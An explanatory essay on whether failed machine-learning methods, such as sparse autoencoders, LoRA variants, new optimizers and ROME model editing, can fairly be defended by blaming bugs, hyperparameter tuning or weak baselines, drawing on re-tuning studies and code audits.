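# Blaming implementation, hyperparameters or untuned baselines when alignment and interpretability methods fail

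## What the reply claims, and what an experiment really tests

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside them. Promising methods from both fields sometimes do badly in careful tests. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported in *AxBench* that sparse autoencoders, a much-studied tool for finding concepts inside a language model, controlled the model's output worse than simpler methods, including a plain request in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the test had understated how well the tool can work. They got much better scores, though still below prompting, by choosing and labelling the tool's parts differently.

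A negative result is a finding that a method does not do what people hoped, or does no better than something simpler. The method's defenders often answer that the code had a bug, the settings were poor or the comparison was unfair, so the result does not count against the idea itself. This answer, the implementation reply, is sometimes correct, but anyone can give it about almost any result. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) write in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that a technique's proponents "can always find fault with the details of the setup", and that in many cases the proponents may be right.

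### The parts of an experiment

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers train it on examples, the training data, and adjust the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. The network barely learns in the time available if the rate is too small, and training can become unstable if it is too large. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses before training, and most methods have several. To choose among possible values, the researcher trains the network repeatedly with different ones and compares the results on validation data, which the network did not train on. The researcher keeps a further set, the test data, unused until the end. This separation matters because anyone who tries many models on the held-out data and reports the best one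 will overestimate how good it is, as Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues warn in *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for science that relies on machine learning.

Results also depend on luck, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, which are fixed by a number called the seed. When Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier 20 times and changed only the seed, its error ranged from 22.4 to 23.0 percent. A 0.3-point win in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

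Settings can matter more than seeds. The same team took one popular optimizer (a rule for updating the weights) and searched for good settings in a narrow range and a broad one, both of which looked reasonable beforehand. With 20 tries per search, the classifier's median error was 23.3 percent for the narrow range and 24.3 percent for the broad one. Dahl and colleagues conclude that most training algorithms are really templates. A template can't be run until its settings are filled in, so an experiment also tests the procedure for filling them in.

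Finally, researchers need a measure that turns behaviour into a number, and a baseline, which is the simpler or older method they compare the new one with.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Many of the disputed methods work on activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and researchers often assume that concepts correspond to directions in that space.

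A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one such direction. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and uses the total as evidence that the concept is present. Researchers train it on examples labelled by whether they contain the concept. Steering uses directions to change the model's behaviour. The researcher alters the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of the direction for "baseball", and checks whether the output becomes about baseball. The size of that multiple is another hyperparameter, and results are sensitive to it. Wu and colleagues found that for every steering method they tried, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

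A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for many directions at once and needs no labels. It rests on the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of a few concept directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might combine directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The SAE is a small network that tries to recover those ingredients. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and each entry in the list is a latent. Its decoder stores one direction per latent, multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. In symbols:

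a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a is the list of latents and x̂ is the reconstruction. The W's and b's are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, while a penalty or cap keeps most latents at zero. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per token.

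Take an invented activation of only three numbers, (3, 4, 2.1), and an SAE with four latents. Suppose latent 1 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent 2 has the direction (0, 0, 1). For latent 1 the encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For latent 2 it gets 2.1, which a small learned offset trims to 2, and the remaining two latents come out at zero. The decoder then adds:

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2)

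The copy misses the third number by 0.1, so the loss is 0.01, and the L0 for this token is 2. If latent 1 stands for "country" and latent 2 for "starts with C", the SAE has turned three unreadable numbers into a short description.

Now suppose the researcher had allowed only one active latent per token. Latent 1 alone gives (3, 4, 0), with a loss of 4.41. If the two concepts often occur together, the SAE can lower its loss by replacing both clean directions with a blend, roughly (0.55, 0.74, 0.39), which reconstructs this activation almost perfectly but represents neither concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produced this kind of blending in SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. So a tester who finds that the latents match no concept can't tell from the bad score whether the theory about activations is wrong or L0 was set to 1 when it should have been 2.

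### Why a bad score does not locate the fault

The difficulty is much older than machine learning. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including the theories behind the instruments. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem's example was Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, when Newton's system implied the reverse. Duhem thought this showed that the system as a whole was wrong, but not whether the error was the idea that light consists of tiny projectiles.

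Blaming another assumption in the group can be excellent science or a dead end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also misbehaved, they kept Newton's mechanics again and postulated a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly went unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. The two replies had the same logical form and differed in whether anyone could find the proposed planet.

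Automated research faces the same ambiguity. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, studied systems in which language models propose machine-learning experiments, write the code and decide what to try next. Such systems usually build on whatever scored best, but the score depends on both the merit of the idea and the quality of the code. In one maze task, the score-driven searches found the right idea, a network with a memory, but dropped it after some unstable early runs. A model that had trained on the record of its own search returned to the idea, refined it and outperformed the rest.

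*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper on using language models in social science, warns against concluding that a model is fundamentally incapable of a task when the prompt is at fault. It warns equally against blaming the prompt for a fundamental limitation, which leads researchers to spend effort on an improvement "that may never come".

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the ailment from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Machine-learning researchers are somewhat closer to the watchmaker, because they can often change one part of an experiment, keep the rest the same and run it again. The reply that the implementation was at fault is therefore testable if whoever makes it names the faulty part.

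### Bugs, poor tuning and unfair comparisons

Alleging a bug means claiming that the code did not run the method as described. If so, fixing the code without changing any settings should raise the score enough to overturn the negative result. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI assistance, describes a clear example. An AI agent ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It later found that the code was building a large matrix it did not need. With the matrix replaced, the method ran and improved significantly on the baseline. But finding a bug is not enough, since research code of any size is likely to contain a few. If the score does not change after the fix, the bug was real but did not cause the failure.

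The poor-tuning reply claims that the method was implemented correctly but run with the wrong settings. If so, a wider search should find settings at which the method works, and it should keep working at those settings with new seeds and on fresh test data. Otherwise the search has only found a lucky run. The method should also gain more from the extra search than its rival does, because extra tries tend to raise any method's best score. Poor tuning is harder to rule out than a bug, because there is always some setting that nobody has tried. If a sceptic searches the range that the defenders recommend and finds nothing that works, the reply becomes less plausible but is not refuted. It would help if inventors named the range in advance. Dahl and colleagues complain that new training algorithms rarely come with enough guidance on how to tune them. Without that guidance, defenders can decide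 what the proper settings were after a failure is reported.

The complaint that a comparison was unfair is about the baseline or the measure, so the method itself may have run well. Fixing the baseline or the measure should change the ranking, but it need not change the method's output. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, observe that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. They also grant that the comparison matters for most practical uses. This seems right, because whether a baseline is fair depends on the question. Someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball has good reason to ask whether a prompt would be enough.

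Kapoor and colleagues note that accuracy is a misleading measure when nearly all the examples belong to one class. If 95 of 100 texts are harmless, a detector that labels everything harmless scores 95 percent, while one that catches all five harmful texts but raises six false alarms scores 94. A measure with a defect like this should also give misleading scores to methods that everyone agrees are sound, so a defender of a failed method can check whether the measure is at fault by running one of those methods through the same test.

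Whatever a defender blames for the failure, the repair has to change only that. *The Agentic Researcher* recommends changing exactly one thing per experiment. A defender who fixes a bug, retunes the method and swaps the benchmark all at once may well get a better score, but this would show only that some version of the method can do well on some benchmark, not why the method failed the first time.

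### Weak baselines cut two ways

Complaints about baselines are usually used to challenge positive results. Researchers who propose a method also choose and tune the methods it is compared with. Dahl and colleagues point out that even in good faith it is easy to give the new method an advantage; the least careful experiments tend to look the most impressive. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) traces overly positive results in work on the equations of fluid flow to this problem. In 2020, for example, Liu and colleagues reported that RAdam, a modified version of the standard optimizer Adam, outperformed Adam on image classification and translation. A year later Ma and Yarats tuned Adam's warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, and Adam did as well as RAdam or slightly better.

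Someone defending a failed method has to argue that the baseline was implemented and tuned properly and the method was not. Showing that the baseline was weak would hurt the defense, because losing to a weak baseline is stronger evidence against the method.

Researchers once defended Adam itself this way. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues found that Adam and its relatives did much worse on new data than an older optimizer, gradient descent with momentum. Choi and colleagues replied in 2019 that the finding held only when two of Adam's settings were left at their defaults and the learning rate stayed constant throughout training. They tested this by tuning all of Adam's settings and letting the learning rate decay, and Adam then matched the older method or slightly beat it.

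Such complaints have some initial credibility because a critic has less reason than a method's inventor to spend weeks getting it to work, and may know less about how to do so. They are most credible when the critic tuned a rival method but left the criticized one at its defaults, and less credible when the critic tuned each method separately, as Wu and colleagues did.

Even then, equal care is hard to define. Twenty tries cover one setting fairly thoroughly but six settings very thinly, so giving each method the same number of tries favours those with fewer settings. Dahl and colleagues accept this in their benchmark, which deliberately rewards algorithms that are easy to tune. A defender can reasonably answer that a young method deserves a longer search than a finished product. That is a reason to keep working on the method, but it doesn't change the result at 20 tries.

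## Re-tuning studies: what happens to claimed gains under equal tuning

Researchers can check a complaint about poor tuning by re-tuning every method with similar care. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the compute they use, before reporting a method's best score. Most re-tuning studies test whether a published gain remains once the older method is properly tuned too. They therefore test the implementation reply mainly for baselines, which lost the original comparison without anyone defending them.

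### How the winner depends on the number of tries

Suppose a researcher picks n settings at random, trains a method once with each and keeps the best validation score. More tries can only help, and Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a formula for how much. Write V for the score at one random setting. The best of n scores is no higher than some value v only if all n scores are no higher than v. The tries are independent, so this happens with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that the best score falls below v leaves the probability that it is exactly v. The expected best score is the sum of all possible scores, each weighted by that probability:

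E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

Now take two invented methods. Method A scores 0.80 at every setting, so tuning does nothing for it. Method B scores 0.90 at one setting in ten and 0.70 at the rest. For B, P(V ≤ 0.70) is 0.9 and P(V ≤ 0.90) is 1, so its expected best score is

0.70 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 0.70 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Tries per method | A's expected best | B's expected best | Chance that B wins |
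|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.754 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.876 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.899 | 99% |

B overtakes A at seven tries, but it wins only 52 percent of the time at that point, so two careful teams with the same budget could easily publish opposite results. A team that tries three settings of each method will probably report that B doesn't work, and a team that tries 50 will almost certainly report that B is better, though neither has made a mistake. A sparse autoencoder that worked only in a narrow range of L0 would behave like method B.

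A sceptic can use the same arithmetic. Suppose B's defenders say that a tenth of the settings in some range work. If they are right, 29 random tries would all miss those settings with probability 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent, so 29 failures would be good evidence against the claim. The same failures would be almost no evidence against the claim that one setting in a thousand works, because 29 tries would then all fail 97 percent of the time.

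In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Dodge and colleagues estimate them from the tries a researcher has already run. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate of the expected best score too low on average. The formula draws from those tries with replacement, so it can draw the same mediocre setting twice. If many researchers each ran ten tries of method B and applied the formula to their own results, their estimates would average 0.799, just below A's expected best score, while B's true value is 0.830. Tang and colleagues recommend averaging the best score over every possible set of n different tries, which removes the bias. In one of their simulations, with 25 tries per method, the original estimate ranked a simple network above a more complex one that was better. Underestimating the best score in this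 way makes methods that need a lot of tuning look like failures.

Dodge and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can change with the amount of tuning. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings each for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network, which had to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about ten tries, and the network was ahead after that. They also compared three ways of representing words for a classifier. One was best with less than two hours of computing, another with between six hours and a day, and the third with ten days.

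They also point out that some comparisons hold up even when the tuning budgets were unequal. If a method wins with a smaller search, giving it a larger one would not change the result, whereas a win by the method with the larger search could be due to either the method or the search. Blaming poor tuning is therefore a weak defense when the failed method was searched more thoroughly than its competitor. The number of settings tried is only a rough guide, though, because people may already know which settings to try from years of experience with a familiar method, and that experience isn't counted in the tuning budget.

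Readers often can't check whether methods were tuned equally. Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 50 experimental papers from a 2018 language processing conference. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10 percent reported the number of tries and 8 percent the range searched.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution for searching over its settings, and they want inventors to supply both. They compared versions of Adam and of gradient descent on nine tasks. Tuning only Adam's learning rate and leaving its other settings at their defaults was the choice most likely to perform best, whatever number of tries was allowed. On the classification tasks, searching over all of Adam's settings gave lower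 average scores up to about 16 tries and helped on some tasks only after that. The gradient descent variants were about 20 percent behind with few tries and 10 percent behind with many.

This complicates Choi and colleagues' defence of Adam, which depended on tuning all its settings. Teja S and colleagues object that Choi's team chose a separate search range for each problem, which assumes that the user already knows roughly where the good settings are. Both results can be true, because Adam may perform very well at its best settings while a user who has a small tuning budget and doesn't know where to search may still do better by leaving most settings at their defaults.

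### Older methods that caught up

Studies in several fields of machine learning had already shown that careful tuning can erase years of apparent progress. In 2017 Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, a 1990s network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, with more elaborate designs that had since outscored it at predicting text. They gave the LSTM about 1,500 rounds of automated tuning on a standard collection of news text, and under equal tuning it beat the newer designs. A year later Lucic and colleagues compared variants of the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that learn to produce images by competing with each other. Most variants reached similar scores when they had enough tuning and random restarts.

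Musgrave and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020 for metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together. Papers in that field had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but when Musgrave and colleagues compared the methods under uniform conditions, the improvement was marginal at best.

### LoRA and its variants

Two studies from 2026 repeated this exercise for LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which is a popular way to fine-tune language models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task. Changing all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

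W′ = W + (α/r) × A × B

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and B would then have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The shared dimension, 8, is the rank r, and α is a scaling factor. The researcher then trains 65,536 numbers instead of the almost 17 million in W.

Dozens of variants followed, many with impressive results. PiSSA, for instance, starts A and B from the dominant components of W, where plain LoRA starts one matrix at random and the other at zero. PiSSA's inventors reported an improvement of around 10 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 papers on such variants had chosen their settings. Forty-six had used a fixed learning rate, and only one had searched over learning rate, batch size and rank together. (The batch size is the number of examples the network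 processes before each update.)

In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 variants at eight learning rates each, from one millionth to one thousandth. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K. At the lowest learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 percent and plain LoRA scored 52.82, so a paper that used only this rate could have reported a gain of 11 points. At a rate a hundred times higher, plain LoRA scored 75.51 percent and the best variant scored 75.59, a difference of one problem out of the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set.

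He and colleagues also explain why the gap closed. Plain LoRA's updates are very small at first. LoRA-GA uses the training data to choose its starting matrices, and its first gradients, which determine the updates, are about 100 times larger. A very low learning rate therefore holds plain LoRA back much more than LoRA-GA, and raising the rate gives plain LoRA most of the benefit of LoRA-GA's starting point.

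Lee and colleagues ran a broader search, with nine variants, four models and repeated runs. Some of their results for a one-billion-parameter model show that the choice of a single learning rate can determine which variant scores highest. The scores are percentages on mathematics problems, averaged over three runs with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
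| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Best of 12 rates | 20.5 | 20.7 |

PiSSA looks clearly better at the two lower learning rates, and LoRA does at the highest. Their best scores differ by 0.2 points, less than the roughly 0.8 points by which each method varied between runs. Across the other models and tasks, all the methods' best scores were generally within one or two points of each other.

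Lee and colleagues then looked for a cause they could measure independently of the final scores. In theory, the best learning rate is lower where the loss curves more sharply, because a large step overshoots. They measured this curvature at the start of training and found it about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA. In the search on one of their smaller models, PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. The curvature accounts for the direction and rough size of this difference in learning rate, which makes the tuning explanation considerably more convincing than the scores alone would.

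Shared settings can also be unfair to the new method. Dropout is a common technique that randomly blanks out some inputs during training. In He and colleagues' tests, it barely changed the results of most variants, but LoRA-GA fell from 72.02 to 51.33 percent because its starting matrices are calculated on the assumption of no dropout. A study that used dropout for every method would have made LoRA-GA look like a failure, and its defenders would have been right to blame the setting.

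Neither study rules out that some variants improve on LoRA. He and colleagues used one fixed seed, so they can't tell whether a one-problem lead would hold in another run. Lee and colleagues found small differences that depended on rank, with PiSSA up to 1.67 points behind LoRA at low ranks and up to 0.33 points ahead at high ranks. They also name LoRA-One as an exception, though they did not test it. Its inventors had searched widely over learning rates and still reported a gain of about 2 percent. But the simplest explanation for the large gains in earlier papers is that plain LoRA had been running at the wrong learning rate. LoRA's users could have blamed its poor results in those papers on tuning, and they would have been correct.

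### A disputed ranking of optimizers

Re-tuning has been more contentious for the optimizers that train language models from scratch. The standard optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. As *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains, AdamW rescales the update for each weight separately, without using the arrangement of the weights in matrices. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo use that arrangement. Their advocates measure success as a speedup over AdamW. A speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW would need 1.4 times as much training to reach the same loss, the model's error in predicting text.

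*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW. The inventors of several others had claimed that theirs were about twice as fast as AdamW, but many had taken their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, for a model with 100 million weights, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have seemed twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a tuned AdamW.

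They ran their own search in stages. For each optimizer, at six combinations of model size and amount of data, they varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped that much. They then identified the settings whose best values shifted as models grew, tuned only those on six more combinations, and fitted a curve to predict good values for models that would take too much compute to tune directly. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimizer, so copying settings between optimizers is unfair.

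After equal tuning, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best rivals' advantage shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, this advantage no longer improved the model's performance on practical tests. AdamW averaged 67.15 percent across ten of them, and Muon averaged 66.98 percent.

Wen and colleagues noticed that the original SOAP paper, one of the few that tuned AdamW separately, claimed a 1.4x speedup, close to their own measurement. This suggests that tuning the baseline makes a claim more reliable, though it is only one case. Equal tuning is not enough if the surrounding code puts one method at a disadvantage. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW needed an unusually low rate in that code. In Wen and colleagues'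 setup, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with under half a billion parameters.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models in a similar study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, and got a different ranking. At 720 million weights, their two best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, both descendants of AdamW, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon and the other matrix methods beat MARS. Small decisions affected the ranking here too. With small batches, the basic version of Muon did worse than AdamW, but a version that applied weight decay to all the weights came first in the shortest runs.

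Wen and colleagues mainly blame the batch size. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction for an update, and AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out noise, so small batches would favor them. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of roughly 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never went below 400,000.

Semenov and colleagues' results do not fit that explanation very well. In their tests on the smallest models, MARS did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens but improved as the batches grew, rising to second place at 262,000. It was also one of the two best optimizers at 720 million weights, where the batches held a million tokens. Wen and colleagues explain those larger runs differently. They say that Semenov's team used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models, while their own searches at a similar size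 found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. This explanation seems more promising than the first, and it would be easy to test by repeating the 720-million-weight comparison at the higher rates. Wen and colleagues describe their account as an initial investigation, so the disagreement is unresolved for now. Both studies are careful, and both teams' criticisms of the other's settings are plausible.

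### Settings that stop working at larger scale

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the new optimizers' advantage shrank at larger sizes because of how their hyperparameters were set, not because the optimizers became less effective. Tuning a large model dozens of times is too expensive, so researchers tune a small one and use a rule to transfer the settings to the large one. If that rule suits AdamW better than Muon, Muon will appear less effective as models grow.

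They derived a separate learning-rate rule for each optimizer by requiring that one update change each layer's output by about the same amount, whatever the layer's width. When a layer's width doubles, Adam's learning rate should halve, but Muon's should stay the same for most of the network. Based on experiments, they added a second rule that the amount by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step should be inversely proportional to width.

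Qiu and colleagues trained models with the same four combinations of width and depth as Wen's team, from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights by their own count. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model and used the scaling rules to choose settings for the larger ones. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of around 1.4× at every size. When the learning rate and weight decay stayed fixed as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1×.

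These experiments come close to what a good reply blaming implementation needs. Qiu and colleagues named the faulty part in advance and showed that the gain disappears when the wrong rule replaces the right one. For Muon, removing either the learning-rate rule or the weight-decay rule made the results worse. To check that they had not handicapped the baseline, they also tried halving or doubling the learning rate or weight decay that their rules gave for the larger models, including those trained with AdamW, and this never improved the result.

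The disputed differences in loss are also small. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in the computing power needed to reach it. By that estimate, the difference between a speedup of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is about 1.2 percent of the loss, which a slightly wrong hyperparameter setting could easily hide.

It is less certain that this happened in Wen and colleagues' study. They fitted a curve to predict good settings at larger sizes, but the learning rate was the only Muon setting they adjusted for scale, whereas for AdamW they also adjusted weight decay. Qiu and colleagues warn that a way of setting weight decay that suits AdamW can be far from the best for Muon. Wen's team checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, but only for AdamW. Muon's weight decay is therefore a plausible source of the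 error. However, the studies also differ in data, batch size and length of training, and the October 2026 version of Wen and colleagues' paper still gives the figure of 1.1. The most direct test would be to repeat their largest Muon runs with a new search over weight decay.

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites an even higher estimate of Muon's advantage, from a benchmark in which it was up to twice as efficient as AdamW. The dispute is about whether a real but modest gain survives in larger models, and an experiment that stops at 1.4 billion weights can't settle that for models hundreds of times larger.

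An earlier dispute over the learning rate ended differently, because the proponents changed their claim. In 2018 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that can do equally well when trained alone, if it keeps its original starting weights. Liu and colleagues replied later that year that the original weights helped only at a low learning rate. At the higher rate that gave the best accuracy, new random weights worked just as well.

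Frankle and colleagues later found small networks that trained well at normal learning rates, but only when started from weights saved a little way into training. For larger networks, the weights from before training were not enough. The learning rate did determine whether the effect appeared, so it was reasonable to argue about it, but tuning it did not make the first version of the idea work in the hard cases. The idea held up only after it was amended to be about weights from early in training instead of the initial ones.

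### How often tuning is to blame

Wen and colleagues tested ten rivals to AdamW, and He and colleagues tested 20 LoRA variants. Hardly any of these methods kept the large gains their inventors had claimed. But we can't reliably estimate from these studies how often claimed gains hold up under equal tuning, because researchers tend to re-test claims they already doubt. Suppose a field has 1,000 published gains, of which 100 are due to poorly tuned baselines. If critics re-test the 50 most suspicious and find that 40 are spurious, the failure rate is 80 percent among the re-tested gains but only 10 percent across the field.

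The selection in the recent studies was less extreme. He et al. chose variants that had appeared at leading conferences, and Wen et al. chose optimizers that were widely used, recent or representative of a type. Their results are probably informative about prominent methods in those two areas. They are less informative about machine learning in general, and even less so about interpretability, where a method can fail for reasons unrelated to a learning rate. Dodge et al. used a random sample, but they counted missing information, and a paper that leaves out its number of tries may still have a correct result.

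Re-tests of published successes also do not measure the share of failed methods that would work if someone tuned them properly, which is the rate that matters for the implementation reply. A failed method that later recovers makes an interesting paper, as Qiu and colleagues' work does, but a team that spends a month re-tuning a failed method and fails again has much less reason to write it up. Published rescues will therefore make the reply look more reliable than it is, by an unknown amount.

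The studies are more useful for showing how much bad settings can change a score. A poor learning rate lowered LoRA's score on GSM8K by more than 20 points, and an unsuitable dropout setting lowered LoRA-GA's score by about as much. A method that loses by ten points at a single learning rate has hardly been tested. If it still loses by ten points after a search across the whole range its inventors recommend, with several seeds, its defenders need to identify something else that was wrong with the test.

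## Code audits: when a bug or missing detail was the cause

Tuning a method's hyperparameters is unlikely to reveal that its code differs from what its inventors described. To find the difference, someone has to read the code alongside the mathematics. Researchers who did this for ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact in a language model, traced a severe failure to a mismatch between two vectors.

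### How ROME edits a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built ROME to test an idea about where language models store facts. They gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Some of the most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and came mainly from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

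Meng and colleagues therefore hypothesized that a middle-layer MLP works like a lookup table. A vector representing the subject, the key, goes in, and a vector representing what the model knows about the subject, the value, comes out. If so, they should be able to rewrite one entry and leave the others alone. ROME does this by changing one weight matrix, W, which turns a key k into a value Wk:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

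Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v is the value that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by numerical search. The model currently retrieves the value Wk, so v − Wk is the change needed. C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, helps keep the edit from disturbing other facts. The ᵀ turns a column into a row, and a column times a row gives a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose rows are all multiples of one another.

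The denominator is a single number that scales the edit so that Ŵk equals v, the value the researcher wanted. Multiplying Ŵ by k puts (C⁻¹k)ᵀk in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels, leaving Wk + v − Wk = v.

A subject's key depends on the words before it. To make edits work in different contexts, Meng and colleagues put each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject and averaged the resulting keys to get k.

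### The edits that wrecked the model

In early 2024, two groups reported that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. After such an edit, the model might repeat the same word endlessly, and it could no longer do other tasks, recall earlier edits or accept new ones. This looked like a serious objection to editing facts by changing weights directly.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, noticed that the harmful edits changed the weights by unusually large amounts. They found nothing in ROME's derivation to explain this, so they turned to the released code. The derivation has one key, but the code used two: the averaged key, k̄, and the key from the plain prompt with no text in front of it, k₀. It calculated the change to W as

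(v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀)

The denominator now combines two different vectors, so it can be close to zero if they point in unrelated directions. In an invented example that ignores C, the averaged key is (2, 1), and its dot product with itself is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Replacing one copy with a plain key of (2.1, 0.9) gives 5.1, so the mistake hardly matters. But a plain key of (−0.5, 1.02) gives 0.02, and dividing by 0.02 instead of 5 makes the edit 250 times as large.

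Gupta and colleagues corrected the code to use the averaged key everywhere, calling the result r-ROME. They tested it on 5,000 facts, first editing a fresh copy of the model for each fact, then making all the edits in sequence to a single copy. They measured efficacy, the percentage of edits after which the model assigns the new fact a higher probability than the old one, and generalization, the same percentage for paraphrased prompts.

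| Model and test | Efficacy, original code | Efficacy, r-ROME | Generalization, original code | Generalization, r-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, separate edits | 99.92 | 99.74 | 96.29 | 99.09 |
| GPT-2-XL, separate edits | 99.94 | 98.98 | 96.38 | 95.75 |
| GPT-J, edits in a row | 62.43 | 97.92 | 59.12 | 96.23 |

The sudden collapses stopped, which made long runs of edits possible. Results for separate edits changed much less, and generalization fell slightly on GPT-2-XL. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the plain key everywhere. This version kept an efficacy of 99.94 percent over the long run of edits, so mixing the keys caused the problem, rather than either key alone.

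### Predicting which edits fail

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch and asked why it ruined only some edits. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for harmful ones. In nearly all the harmful edits to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt.

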